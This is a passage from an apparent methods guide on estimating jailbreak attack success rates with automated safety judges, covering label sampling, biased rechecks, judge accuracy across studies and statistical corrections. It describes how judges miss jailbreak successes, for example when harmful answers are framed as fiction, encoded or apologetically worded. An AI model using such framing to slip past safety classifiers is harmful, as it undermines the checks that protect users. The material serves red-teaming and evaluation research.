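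This is a reason to label more of the cases the judge marked as failures. In this example, the best split of 400 labels for estimating the true success rate would be about 27 from the cases marked as successes and 373 from those marked as failures. A team that also wants to estimate the judge's precision needs more than 27 labels from the marked successes, so a less uneven split is sensible.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows that the responses no judge flags can include many harmful ones. The study scored four million attempts on a small Qwen model with two judges, Granite and the HarmBench classifier, then labelled 500 responses, sampled by verdict. Granite had caught 85% of the harmful responses that at least one judge had flagged. But 3 of the 96 labelled responses that neither judge had flagged were also harmful. If those 96 were a random sample of the roughly 3.8 million unflagged responses,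 the judges together missed about 120,000 harmful responses and caught about 29,000. Granite's sensitivity would then be around 17%. This estimate rests on only three harmful responses, but even the low end of the 95% interval for the rate of harmful responses among those unflagged would put Granite's sensitivity at about 35%.

The same study left out 37 responses whose labels were uncertain. The largest flagged group had 11 harmful responses, 79 harmless ones and 10 unclear ones. The harmful share is 11% if the unclear responses are counted as harmless and 21% if they are all counted as harmful. In a group of 166,000 responses, that is the difference between about 18,000 successes and 35,000. Both figures can be reported without any extra labeling.

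Uneven weights also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. In Bin Safi's second set of responses, each label on a refusal stood for about 36 responses. The study calculated that its two human samples, of 99 and 89 rated responses, were only as informative as 59 and 33 equally weighted ones. They were still enough to show a gap between the human labels and those of the model that served as reference judge. In the first set, 27.1% of responses complied according to the human labels, compared with 16.5% according to the model's.

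Some teams label only the responses that the judge flagged. Schwinn and colleagues did this with the StrongREJECT judge because most of the other responses were plain refusals. Their labels can therefore show StrongREJECT's precision but not its sensitivity. FAR.AI balanced 400 of its 600 labelled responses by verdict, so its error rates need reweighting to estimate the rates for a whole scan.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

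Human labels contain mistakes, but rechecking only the responses where the judge and the label disagree makes the judge look better than a full recheck would. In this practice, which medical statisticians call discrepant resolution, a second reader reviews each disagreement, and the team corrects the label if that reader sides with the judge.

An appendix to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) shows why checking only the cases where two tests disagree can overstate a test's accuracy. In its example, 220 people take a new test and an older, imperfect one. The tests agree on 211 people and disagree on nine. A definitive examination of those nine shows that the new test was right about eight of them. After the corrections, the new test seems to have found 45 of 46 ill people, a sensitivity of 98%. In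 fact 51 people were ill and the test found 44 of them, or 86%. Both tests had missed the same six ill people, who were never examined further because the tests agreed.

This kind of recheck can turn disagreements into agreements, but never the reverse. According to the guidance, even deciding by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement.

Blinding keeps reviewers from favouring the judge, but if they recheck only the labels it disagrees with, any change they make still raises its agreement. Timm and colleagues rechecked all 84 disagreements, with reviewers seeing only the request and the response, and 18 labels changed. The judge's miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%, its false-positive rate fell from 2.9% to 2.3%, and its overall agreement with the labels rose from 86% to 89%. Choosing the 84 labels by coin flip would have changed about 42 of them and raised agreement to 93%, making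 the judge look better than the actual recheck did. If a recheck of the other 516 responses had changed 3.5% of their labels, the 18 new disagreements would have cancelled out the gain in agreement.

The original labels may have made the judge look worse than it is, since some of the 84 disagreements were labelling mistakes. The right figure may lie between those from the two sets of labels, and Timm and colleagues published both sets. To find it, a team has to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well, and weight the results as in the previous example. The FDA says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone. It recommends reporting the original table, with the results of any recheck beside it.

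### When the labels are not good enough to be a reference

Whether a judge's mismatches with the labels count as errors depends on how good the labels are. The FDA reserves the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method. For comparisons with anything less, it tells developers to calculate the same figures but call them positive and negative percent agreement. They should also publish the full two-by-two table and describe the comparison method. Positive percent agreement is the share of labelled successes that the judge also marked as successes. It differs from the share of attacks the judge marked as successes that were also labelled successes, so a report has to say which one it gives.

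The choice of words matters because imperfect labels can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 100 of 2,000 attacks truly succeed. The labellers catch 95% of the successes and wrongly mark 5% of the 1,900 failures as successes, which gives 95 correct success labels and 95 false ones. A perfect judge would match only half of those 190 labels, and reporting that share as its sensitivity would give 50% instead of the true 100%.

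The guidance doesn't bind anyone who scans language models, and it leaves what qualifies as a reference standard to each field's opinion and practice. It allows an expert panel to construct one, ideally before data collection begins and independently of the new test's results. By that measure, labels from two or more blind readers, with a written criterion and a rule for settling disputes, can reasonably serve as a reference standard for a scan. One author's labels are harder to defend. Labels from another language model, like the verifier in the Garak study, support only a claim about agreement with that model.

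Neither overall agreement nor kappa is enough on its own. Bin Safi compared several judges with a reference model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 900 responses that were mostly refusals. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same label as Gemini 78% of the time, but it missed all 128 responses that Gemini had labeled as complying with the harmful request, so its positive percent agreement was zero.

The guidance also rules out any reference that uses the result of the test under study. A majority vote of several judges is therefore not a fair reference for any of those judges.

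### Estimating errors without a reference

Latent-class methods can estimate error rates without reference labels. They treat the correct label for each response as unknown and find the success rate and error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts.

The method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 works well for large groups of labellers. It starts from something like a majority vote and measures each labeller's error rates against it. Then it recalculates the likely correct labels, giving more weight to labellers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

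Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that the error rates of two tests can be estimated without knowing who is ill, if both tests are applied to two populations with different rates of illness. In a scan, the tests are two judges and the populations are two target models. The judges' verdicts on each target model fall into four cells, which provide three independent proportions, or six in total. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two true success rates. The equations can therefore be solved, but only if each judge has the same error rates on both target models, which often isn't the case.

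Both methods, in their standard form, also assume that the judges' mistakes are independent given the true label. If one judge misses a success, another must be no more likely than usual to miss it. Correlated mistakes can make the estimates badly wrong. For example, 1,000 responses might include 200 true successes, 100 in plain language and 100 told as a story. If three judges catch every plain-language success, miss every story and make no other mistakes, they will all label the same 100 responses as successes and the other 900 as failures. A latent-class model will fit these verdicts perfectly and estimate a success rate of 10%, with no errors by any judge. The true rate is 20%, and each judge has a sensitivity of 50%.

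Real judges have blind spots like this. On one of Bin Safi's sets of responses, the reference model found 26 harmful answers that the target had presented as fiction. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B come from different companies, but neither recognised any of the 26 as compliance. Schwinn and colleagues also found requests on which their judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels.

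More complex models can allow for some shared errors, but no one can tell from the verdicts alone which model is right. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different sensitivities, and it recommends reporting results under a range of assumptions. In the example with the stories, that range would have to include both 10% and 20%. A person who read 50 randomly chosen "failures" would probably find five or six of the stories.

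## Measuring the judge against the labels

A tester who has reference labels can count how often a judge is wrong. Researchers have done this many times, with very different results. HarmBench's classifier agreed with people on 90% of responses in one study and on only 45% in part of another. Much of the difference seems to come from which responses the researchers labelled, so an accuracy figure from one scan may not hold for the next.

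### Four success rates for the same responses

Gao ran four judges on 596 responses that HarmBench's developers had collected to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label. One judge was the HarmBench classifier. The others were small general models, Phi-3.5-mini and the 7-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Gao asked each general model to say in one word whether the response complied with the harmful request.

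The paper gives each judge's precision and sensitivity but not its ASR, which a reader has to work out. Phi-3.5-mini caught 175 successes, and its sensitivity was 64.8%, so the set contains 175 / 0.648, or 270, successes. The counts for the two Qwen models lead to about the same total. Phi-3.5-mini's precision was 81.0%, so it marked 175 / 0.810, or 216, responses as successes. The same steps give the rest of the table:

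| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Youden's J | Marked as successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 83% | 0.81 | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% | 81% | 0.52 | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 99% | 94% | 0.16 | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 99% | 89% | 0.05 | 18 | 3% |
| Human labels | | | | | 270 | 45% |

The ASR ranges from 3% to 53% on the same responses, depending on the judge. Precision would have been a poor measure of these judges, because the smallest Qwen model has higher precision than the HarmBench classifier even though it missed 254 of the 270 successes.

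Gao concludes that the classifier flags too much and the general models miss too much. That fits the Qwen models, but Phi-3.5-mini both missed about a third of the successes and had the lowest precision of the four.

The comparison probably favours the classifier, because the classifier's developers built this set to validate it and wrote its instructions to match their labelling rules. Gao also didn't tune the instructions for the general models and left large commercial models for future work. The results show how badly a cheap judge with an untested prompt can do, but not that general models make bad judges.

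Newer small models can have the same weakness. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, asked Qwen 3.5 9B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 4 12B a similar one-word question about labelled HarmBench responses, 45% of which were successes. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.65, and the lowest-scoring model identified only about 2% of the successes. A simple list of refusal phrases scored 0.74.

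The same three models did better when Davis and colleagues split the task into smaller ones. First, the model sees only the response and writes down the request that the response would answer, leaving out anything the response merely repeats or refuses. If nothing is left, the attack counts as a failure. Otherwise, the model writes five decoy requests that resemble the original but ask for something different. It then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and picks whichever asks for the same thing as the original, or neither. The attack counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. F1 rose to between 0.54 and 0.79, but the method needs at least seven model calls for any response that passes the first step.

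Davis and colleagues also report that one attack's ASR ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the judge model. Gao's data compares judges on identical responses, but Davis's team ran the attack separately for each judge and used that judge's verdicts to guide it, so the attack itself may have worked better in some runs than in others.

### Near-chance accuracy on a difficult sample

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic figures. The team tested four open-weight models on 100 HarmBench requests, both unchanged and with four attacks. They compared human labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. The paper gives the number of labels as 6,442 in one place and 6,642 elsewhere. The second figure matches the total number of labels that the team and its paid workers produced.

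For the main test, Schwinn and colleagues took 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of successes and failures from each pairing of attack and target model. Random guessing would be correct about 50% of the time. The judges averaged 57% according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption. When successes and failures are equally common, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus one, so 57% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.14. At that J, a real difference of 50 points between two target models would be measured as 7 points.

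Moving the cutoff would not have helped much. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and JailJudge's values ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

Accuracy also varied with the attack, the target model and the topic. On unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each pairing averaged about 137 responses, so the 13-point gap is only slightly larger than chance could produce, and the researchers picked this example out of many. These two figures are therefore weak evidence of variation, though it is plausible.

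### What "near chance" means here

StrongREJECT had flagged all the labelled responses. The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The paper also notes that the number of responses falls as the score rises from 1 to 5. If it falls at every step, the harmful scores (3, 4 and 5) can't make up more than 60% of the total, which rules out 78%. So only about one in five of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged was harmful according to the human labels.

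This selection removes most plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge. It leaves StrongREJECT's false alarms, which probably look enough like successes to mislead other judges too. An invented scan of 1,000 responses shows how much this matters. StrongREJECT flags 100 of them, including all 20 real successes. A second judge is right about all of the other 900 but does poorly on the flagged ones:

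| | The 100 flagged responses | The whole scan |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 20 | 20 |
| Real failures | 80 | 980 |
| Second judge: sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| Second judge: specificity | 40% | 95% |
| Second judge: Youden's J | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| True success rate | 20% | 2% |
| ASR from the second judge | 62% | 6.2% |

On equal numbers of successes and failures from the flagged responses, this judge would be right 55% of the time, about as often as the judges in the study. Over the whole scan, its J is a respectable 0.65. The judge is still unsuitable for estimating the ASR, because real successes are so rare that its estimate is three times the true rate. "Near chance" therefore describes only how well the judges separated successes from failures that StrongREJECT had already misclassified as successes. The study can't measure their accuracy over all responses.

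The judges also tended to be wrong about the same responses. For three of them, accuracy was between 51% and 59% overall, but only between 17% and 30% on responses that the other three judges had all misjudged. The judges may share blind spots, or they may all flag too many responses as successful attacks. In the second case, the responses that three of them get wrong are mostly failed attacks, which the fourth will probably flag too. Either way, adding more judges of this type would do little to correct the errors. Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear relationship with the human ratings either.

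Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing with requests that are easier to judge. When they kept only the 41 requests on which the judges had been most accurate, average accuracy rose to 70%. Some of that rise is automatic, because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. Dropping the other 59 requests also changes what the ASR measures. If propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, as the paper suggests, a test limited to easy requests could leave out most of the propaganda.

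### A newer judge that mostly misses successes

FAR.AI's judge has the opposite problem. Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini rate each response from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the attacker's goal, and how many items it contained from a list of harmful details written for that goal. An attack counted as a success only if the first two scores reached 0.75 and the third reached 0.5. Requiring all three makes false alarms rare, but a single low score is enough to reject a real success.

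After the review of disagreements, which favours the judge, it matched the labels on 89.0% of the 600 responses. The table breaks its errors down by domain, before and after the review:

| Domain | Successes missed, first labels | Successes missed, after review | Failures flagged, first labels | Failures flagged, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 21 of 61 (34.4%) | 20 of 60 (33.3%) | 0 of 19 | 0 of 20 |
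| Chemical | 10 of 43 (23.3%) | 8 of 42 (19.0%) | 6 of 65 (9.2%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 0 of 92 | 0 of 92 |
| Explosives | 19 of 56 (33.9%) | 14 of 52 (26.9%) | 2 of 81 (2.5%) | 1 of 85 (1.2%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 19 of 56 (33.9%) | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 2 of 83 (2.4%) | 2 of 91 (2.2%) |
| All | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) | 10 of 340 (2.9%) | 8 of 354 (2.3%) |

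With the first labels, the judge seemed equally weak in three domains. After the review, only biology still had a miss rate of about a third. Differences between domains therefore depend partly on labelling mistakes. The samples are also small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at 23% to 46% for biology and 5% to 24% for cyber.

The 89.0% averages two very different groups of responses. The judge was right on 99% of 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two models that rarely comply, and on 84% of the 400 responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

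Timm and colleagues calculated these rates from the raw counts, but they had balanced the sample by verdict, so the counts needed reweighting. In the final counts, the judge had marked 194 of the 400 responses as successes, and 188 of these were real. Of the 206 it had marked as failures, 58 (28%) were also real successes. If the judge marked 20% of all responses from these two models as successes, then out of 1,000 responses it would catch about 194 real successes and miss about 225, a sensitivity of 46% instead of 76%. This estimate is rough because the team also balanced the sample by domain and dataset. Still, if fewer than half of the verdicts in the full scan were successes, the judge probably missed more than 24% of the real successes.

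Missed successes also affect the leaderboard's main measure. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if the judge marks it as successful on at least 75% of the goals in a domain. In biology, the judge detected 40 of 60 successes, or 67%. At that sensitivity, a jailbreak that worked on every biology goal would score about 67% and miss the threshold. This may partly explain why FAR.AI's random search found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it found some for both models in every other domain. Biology jailbreaks can still reach the threshold, since FAR.AI found ten universal ones for the older Grok 4.3 when an expert designed the attacks.

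Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect comparisons between models, because the judge's error rates are similar across them. Their data support this for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, where the judge missed 25% and 23% of the successes. But the final labels contain no successes from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the judge's miss rate on those models is unknown. The first labels included five successes from GPT-5.5, all of which the judge missed, but the reviewers later reclassified them as failures. The leaderboard's two most secure models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, weren't in the validation sample. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for either of these two. The judge's errors alone probably don't explain a gap that large.

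### Grading instructions written for each prompt

FAR.AI's list of harmful details is one way to tell a judge what to look for in a particular response. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, tested a similar idea with DiagSafe, a safety benchmark in English and Chinese. For each prompt, a model writes criteria. Each criterion names one harm that a response might contain and lists exceptions. For a request about inhaling gas from whipped-cream canisters, the criteria include production steps and flattering descriptions of the effects. The judge checks the criteria one by one and records its evidence. A response is unsafe if it meets any criterion and no exception applies.

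The team compared this with two simpler instructions. One was a generic question that asked whether the output was harmful, with no definition of harm. The other added the benchmark's written policy for that category of harm. Three people labelled 236 responses, and these are the shares on which each judge matched the majority label:

| Instructions | Hy3 | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
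| Generic question | 87.3% | 85.2% | 80.5% |
| Policy for the category | 86.9% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Criteria for the prompt | 95.3% | 90.3% | 89.4% |

All three judges did best when given the criteria for each prompt. Hy3 improved from 87.3% to 95.3%, or 19 more correct verdicts. Having written the criteria might have helped Hy3, but the other two models improved as well.

The policy made almost no difference, which is surprising because the human labellers had worked from the same policy. Perhaps the judges couldn't apply general rules to a specific response without more help. The output format may also have mattered, because the judge had to answer in one word with the generic question and the policy, while the criteria required a series of answers with evidence. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making the judge work through the response. A test with a generic list of criteria,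 answered in the same way, would help separate the two effects.

Li and colleagues report only overall agreement, so readers can't tell whether the criteria reduced missed successes, false alarms or both. The responses may also have been fairly clear-cut, since all three people gave the same label in 97.9% of cases.

The criteria also made the judges more consistent with one another. Pairs of judges agreed on 93% to 95% of the responses from all the tested models, compared with 80% to 91% when they used the generic question. But if the criteria for a prompt leave out a harm, every judge that follows them is likely to miss it.

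### Why the accuracy figures differ

The studies differ in their judges, labels and targets, but several of them tested the HarmBench classifier. Its accuracy was 90% in Gao's data and 88.3% in Mu's test on 400 responses from five attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of attacks and defences, found that, of the several judges it tested, this classifier agreed best with human labels, both with and without defences. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy was 45% and 58% in the two examples above. The classifier's age can't explain the gap between these results, because the studies used the same classifier.

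The mix of cases probably explains much of it. Davis and colleagues measured errors separately for six types of response, using labelled examples from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. The table shows the error rates for a list of refusal phrases and for two models that answered the one-word question:

| Type of response | Correct verdict | Refusal phrases | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
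| Generic refusal | Failure | 6% | 3% | 38% |
| Specific refusal | Failure | 12% | 0% | 23% |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | Failure | 0% | 3% | 24% |
| Incoherent text | Failure | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Incomplete answer | Success | 0% | 79% | 26% |
| Substantive answer | Success | 12% | 74% | 30% |

Based on the percentages, each type appears to have had only about 34 responses, so small differences mean little. But some differences are so large that a judge's measured accuracy depends heavily on which types the test set contains. Qwen would be 97% accurate on a set of generic refusals and 26% accurate on a set of substantive answers.

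Sensitivity and specificity can also change when the rule and the success criterion stay the same, because failures come in different types. If 90 of 100 failed attacks ended in a generic refusal and 10 in incoherent text, the phrase list would wrongly flag about 15 of them, giving a specificity of 85%. If an attack that scrambles the prompt instead produced 40 refusals and 60 incoherent replies, the list would wrongly flag about 62, giving a specificity of 38%.

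Removing refusals doesn't always bring a judge close to chance, however. One of Mu's two sets contained no refusals, and 73 of its 330 responses (22%) were successes. StrongREJECT was still 93% accurate on that set. Its precision works out at about 81%, whereas 22% of the responses it flagged for Schwinn and colleagues were successes. The HarmBench classifier came third, behind JADES and StrongREJECT.

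Part of the difference may come from the version of StrongREJECT, since Mu used a newer general model with the StrongREJECT instructions and Schwinn and colleagues used a small trained scorer. The selection of responses also matters, because Mu's include failures that no judge had flagged, while Schwinn and colleagues kept only failures that had misled a judge.

Some attacks make the same kind of selection during a scan. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts the attack as successful if the judge flags any response, so false alarms accumulate. Schwinn and colleagues found that a single flagged response from this attack was weak evidence of a real success. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. A judge validated on ordinary responses from a target model could therefore do much worse on the responses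 this attack selects.

Differences in the success criterion seem a weaker explanation for StrongREJECT's false alarms. Schwinn and colleagues counted partial compliance as success, yet people still rejected 78% of the flagged responses and would have rejected even more under a stricter standard. These differences could explain some of the other judges' misses, since a judge that checks for usable content will reject some of the partial answers that counted as successes.

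The age of the judge matters less than one might expect. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* date from 2024 or earlier, while the FAR.AI and DiagSafe judges date from 2026. But three small models from 2026 did badly when Davis and colleagues gave them a bare question, and much better with a more detailed procedure. Schwinn and colleagues have published their labels, so anyone could run a current judge on the same responses to find out how much of the near-chance result comes from using older judges.

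Harmless framing can also flip a verdict. In Gao's tests, it reversed 57% to 100% of the correct success verdicts from the general models and 3.4% of those from the HarmBench classifier. In *Know Thy Judge*, style alone moved one measure of judge error by up to 0.24. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in *Safer or Luckier?* that apologetic wording could skew judges' preferences by up to 98% and that larger models were not consistently more robust.

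### Validating a judge by attack and target model

Since a judge's errors depend on the responses it scores, the labelled responses should come from the scan that the judge will score. Before measuring the judge, the tester fixes its model version, instructions and cutoff. If the tester used labels to choose between judges or improve the instructions, they need new labels to measure the final version.

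The next step is to draw a random sample from each pairing of attack and target model. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defence, does part of this by taking 50 random responses from each type of attack. Three experts labelled the responses, and the paper compared several candidate judges with the majority label. GPT-4o agreed with that label most often, at 98.3%. This design ensures that every attack appears in the sample, but if an attack works 5% of the time, the tester can expect only two or three successes among its 50 responses, which is far too few to measure sensitivity.

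Sampling by verdict within each pairing helps, as long as the tester weights the results. The number of real successes in the sample limits how precisely the tester can measure sensitivity. If a judge catches 45 of 50 real successes in an unweighted sample, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 79% to 96%. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval runs from 83% to 94%. Uneven weights make both intervals wider.

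After blind labelling, the tester publishes the four counts for every pairing, with the weights. It also helps to note the type of each response, such as a refusal, incoherent text or a partial answer. If the judge's false alarms are nearly all incoherent replies, changing its instructions may fix them.

Some pairings will have no successes in the sample. For these, the report should give the judge's sensitivity as unknown rather than use a figure from a weaker target model. Even if a random sample of 100 responses that the judge marked as failures contains no successes, the true share of successes among all the responses it marked as failures could still be up to about 4%.

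Suppose a tester runs two attacks on two target models and labels 100 random responses from each pairing. Half of the attacks truly succeed in all four:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play: successes caught | 46 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Role-play: failures flagged | 3 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Role-play: ASR | 49% | 48% |
| Encoding: successes caught | 45 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Encoding: failures flagged | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
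| Encoding: ASR | 49% | 27% |

Over all 400 responses, the judge's sensitivity is 78.5% and its specificity is 92%. Sensitivity is 90% for role-play attacks and 67% for encoding attacks, and 91% for target A and 66% for target B. Only the results for each pairing of attack and target show that the judge works well everywhere except on encoding attacks against B, where it misses more than half of the successes. Perhaps B answers in the same code as the request and the judge can't read it.

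A team with too few labels to cover every pairing can start with totals for each attack and each target, then use the remaining labels where the judge looks weakest, which here would be the encoding attacks on target B. The tester could tell the judge to decode replies before grading them, then measure its errors again on new labels from that pairing. If the judge still misses many successes, people can label a larger sample from both targets and compare those results instead. Until then, the report shouldn't present the 22-point gap between A and B as a difference in security.

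## Correcting the rate for judge errors and giving an interval

If half of the attacks succeed, a judge that catches 44% of successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures will give an ASR of 27%, as in the example of encoding attacks on target B. A tester who knows both error rates can work back from 27% to the true rate of 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The corrected rate is less certain than the ASR it replaces because the error rates are also estimates.

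### From the judge's rate to the true rate

The derivation starts from the earlier equation for the expected ASR:

expected ASR = sensitivity × true success rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true success rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true success rate gives:

expected ASR = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true success rate + false-positive rate

Subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by the bracket gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

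true success rate = (ASR − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The denominator is Youden's J, since the false-positive rate is one minus specificity. The formula needs a J above zero.

Suppose a judge marks 180 of 1,000 attempts as successful, an ASR of 18%. The tester has labelled 150 successes and 150 failures from the same target and attacks. The judge correctly classified 132 of the successes (88%) and 141 of the failures (94%), so J is 0.82. The corrected rate is (0.18 − 0.06) / 0.82, or 14.6%.

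If the tester chose which responses to label based on the judge's verdicts, the judge's error rates need reweighting before the correction. If those responses came from the scan itself, the reweighted counts already give an estimate of the true success rate, and the Rogan-Gladen formula returns the same number.

### An interval that includes the judge's errors

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for model-based judges and give a formula for its variance. They write about judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, but the algebra is the same for attacks:

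variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

Here p is the ASR, n is the number of attempts and θ is the corrected rate. Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, measured on m₁ labelled successes and m₀ labelled failures. The three terms in the bracket account for random variation in the scan, uncertainty in specificity and uncertainty in sensitivity. Dividing by J² makes all three larger.

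| Source of uncertainty | Value in the example | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts | 0.000148 | 34% |
| Specificity, from 150 failures | 0.000274 | 63% |
| Sensitivity, from 150 successes | 0.000015 | 3% |

The sum is 0.000437, and dividing by 0.82² gives 0.00065. Its square root, the standard error, is 2.55 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the corrected rate of 14.6%, from 9.6% to 19.6%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 15.6% to 20.4%, which is about half as wide and excludes the corrected rate.

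For the final interval, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which works better in small samples. In this example, the interval runs from 8.9% to 19.3%. They tested the method on 10,000 simulated datasets for each of 21 true rates, using a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Their interval contained the true rate about as often as intended, 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except near the true rate at which the judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

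The table also shows that running a million attempts instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval from ±5.0 points to ±4.1, and that labelling another 150 failures would do about the same. Specificity matters most here because most attacks fail, and the judge can raise a false alarm on each failure. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of labels, a tester with 300 labels would use them on about 71 successes and 229 failures, which would give ±4.5 points. A tester can't know which responses are successes before labelling them, but a random sample of 300 would contain about 44 successes and 256 failures and would also give ±4.5.

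The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true when a scan tries each goal several times. If the 1,000 attempts were ten tries at each of 100 goals, and results for the same goal had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would widen from ±5.0 points to ±7.9. A bootstrap can account for this correlation if it resamples whole goals, along with the labelled responses, and repeats the correction on each resample. A best-of-K rate needs a different correction, based on how often the judge is wrong about whole goals.

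### Multiplying by precision

A simpler rule is to multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged attacks that really succeeded. The HarmBench classifier had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 84% in Gao's data, where 45% of the attacks had succeeded. At that success rate, the expected measured ASR is 52.6%, and multiplying it by the precision of 83% gives 43.8%, close to the true 45%.

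However, precision changes with the true success rate. If the same classifier scores a target on which 5% of attacks succeed, the expected measured ASR is 20.1%. Multiplying that by the old precision gives 16.7%, more than three times the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives (0.201 − 0.16) / 0.814, or 5%.

Measuring precision again on the new target fixes only part of the problem. The product is then the share of attacks that succeeded and that the judge caught, so it leaves out every success the judge missed. For the classifier this hardly matters, because it misses few. In the earlier example of a scan with 500 flagged responses out of 10,000 and a precision of 90%, the rule would give 4.5%, although the estimated true rate was 9.25%. Dividing by sensitivity completes the correction:

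true success rate = ASR × precision / sensitivity

This version requires the precision to come from the scan itself, and it turns out to be useful when successes are rare.

### Rates that could be zero

Suppose the judge from the worked case (sensitivity 88%, specificity 94%) scores a tougher target and reports an ASR of 8%. This judge would be expected to flag 6% of attacks even on a target that resisted all of them, so the uncorrected interval of 6.3% to 9.7% makes the evidence of a weakness look clearer than it is. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with an interval from −2.5% to 7.4%. Lee and colleagues would cut the lower end off at zero because negative rates are impossible. With these labels, the scan can't distinguish any true rate below about 5% from zero.

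If the ASR had been 5%, the corrected rate would have been −1.2%. This can happen by chance, since the judge's 6% false-positive rate is estimated from nine false alarms in 150 failures, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. It can also mean that the judge has a lower false-positive rate on this target than on the one the tester used to measure it. A report should give zero as the estimate, include the upper end of the interval, and mention that the raw calculation was negative.

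Reading the flagged responses gives a much better estimate. At an ASR of 8% there are only 80 of them, and if the true rate is 2.4%, about 21 will be real successes. Even one confirmed success proves that the rate isn't zero. Once all 80 are labelled, the tester can use the second formula and divide 2.1% (21 real successes in 1,000 attempts) by a sensitivity of 88% to get 2.4%. The interval shrinks to roughly 1.4% to 3.4% because the calculation no longer uses the false-positive rate. The tester still has to assume that the judge's sensitivity on this target is close to 88%, which is hard to check on a target that resists most attacks because there are few successes to test the judge on.

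### A pass mark close to the judge's ceiling

When a judge misses successful attacks, a high success rate can look too low. FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak is success on 75% of the goals in a domain, and Timm and colleagues estimate that the judge misses 23.6% of successes. If that estimate is accurate, a jailbreak that worked on every goal would be expected to score 76.4%, barely above the threshold.

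Each domain has 72 goals, so a jailbreak needs 54 successful verdicts to reach the 75% cut. If the judge's misses are independent, a jailbreak that works on every goal would reach the cut only about two times in three. With the published false-positive rate of 2.3%, the Rogan-Gladen estimator corrects a score of 75% to a true success rate of 98%. To select jailbreaks that truly work on 75% of goals, FAR.AI would have to lower the cut to about 58%.

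The biology results suggest that the published error rates don't apply equally to every jailbreak. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes and made no false alarms in 20 failures. Ten jailbreaks scored at least 75% in biology on Grok 4.3, but correcting a score of 75% with these error rates gives an impossible true success rate of 112%. The sample had only 60 biology successes, so the true miss rate could be as low as 23%. The best jailbreaks may also draw out fuller answers, which the judge recognises more easily. A corrected rate above 100% or below zero is a sign that the error rates may not fit the responses.

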